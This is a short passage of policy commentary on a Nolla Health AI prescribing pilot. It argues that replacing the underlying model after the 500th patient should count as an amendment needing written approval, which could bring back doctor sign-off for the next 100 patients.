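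In either pilot, the company might replace the underlying model after the 500th patient. The Nolla Health agreement requires all parties to approve in writing any amendments to the company's proposal and safety protocol. A new model should count as such an amendment, and the state could then go back to requiring a doctor to approve every prescription for the next 100 patients.
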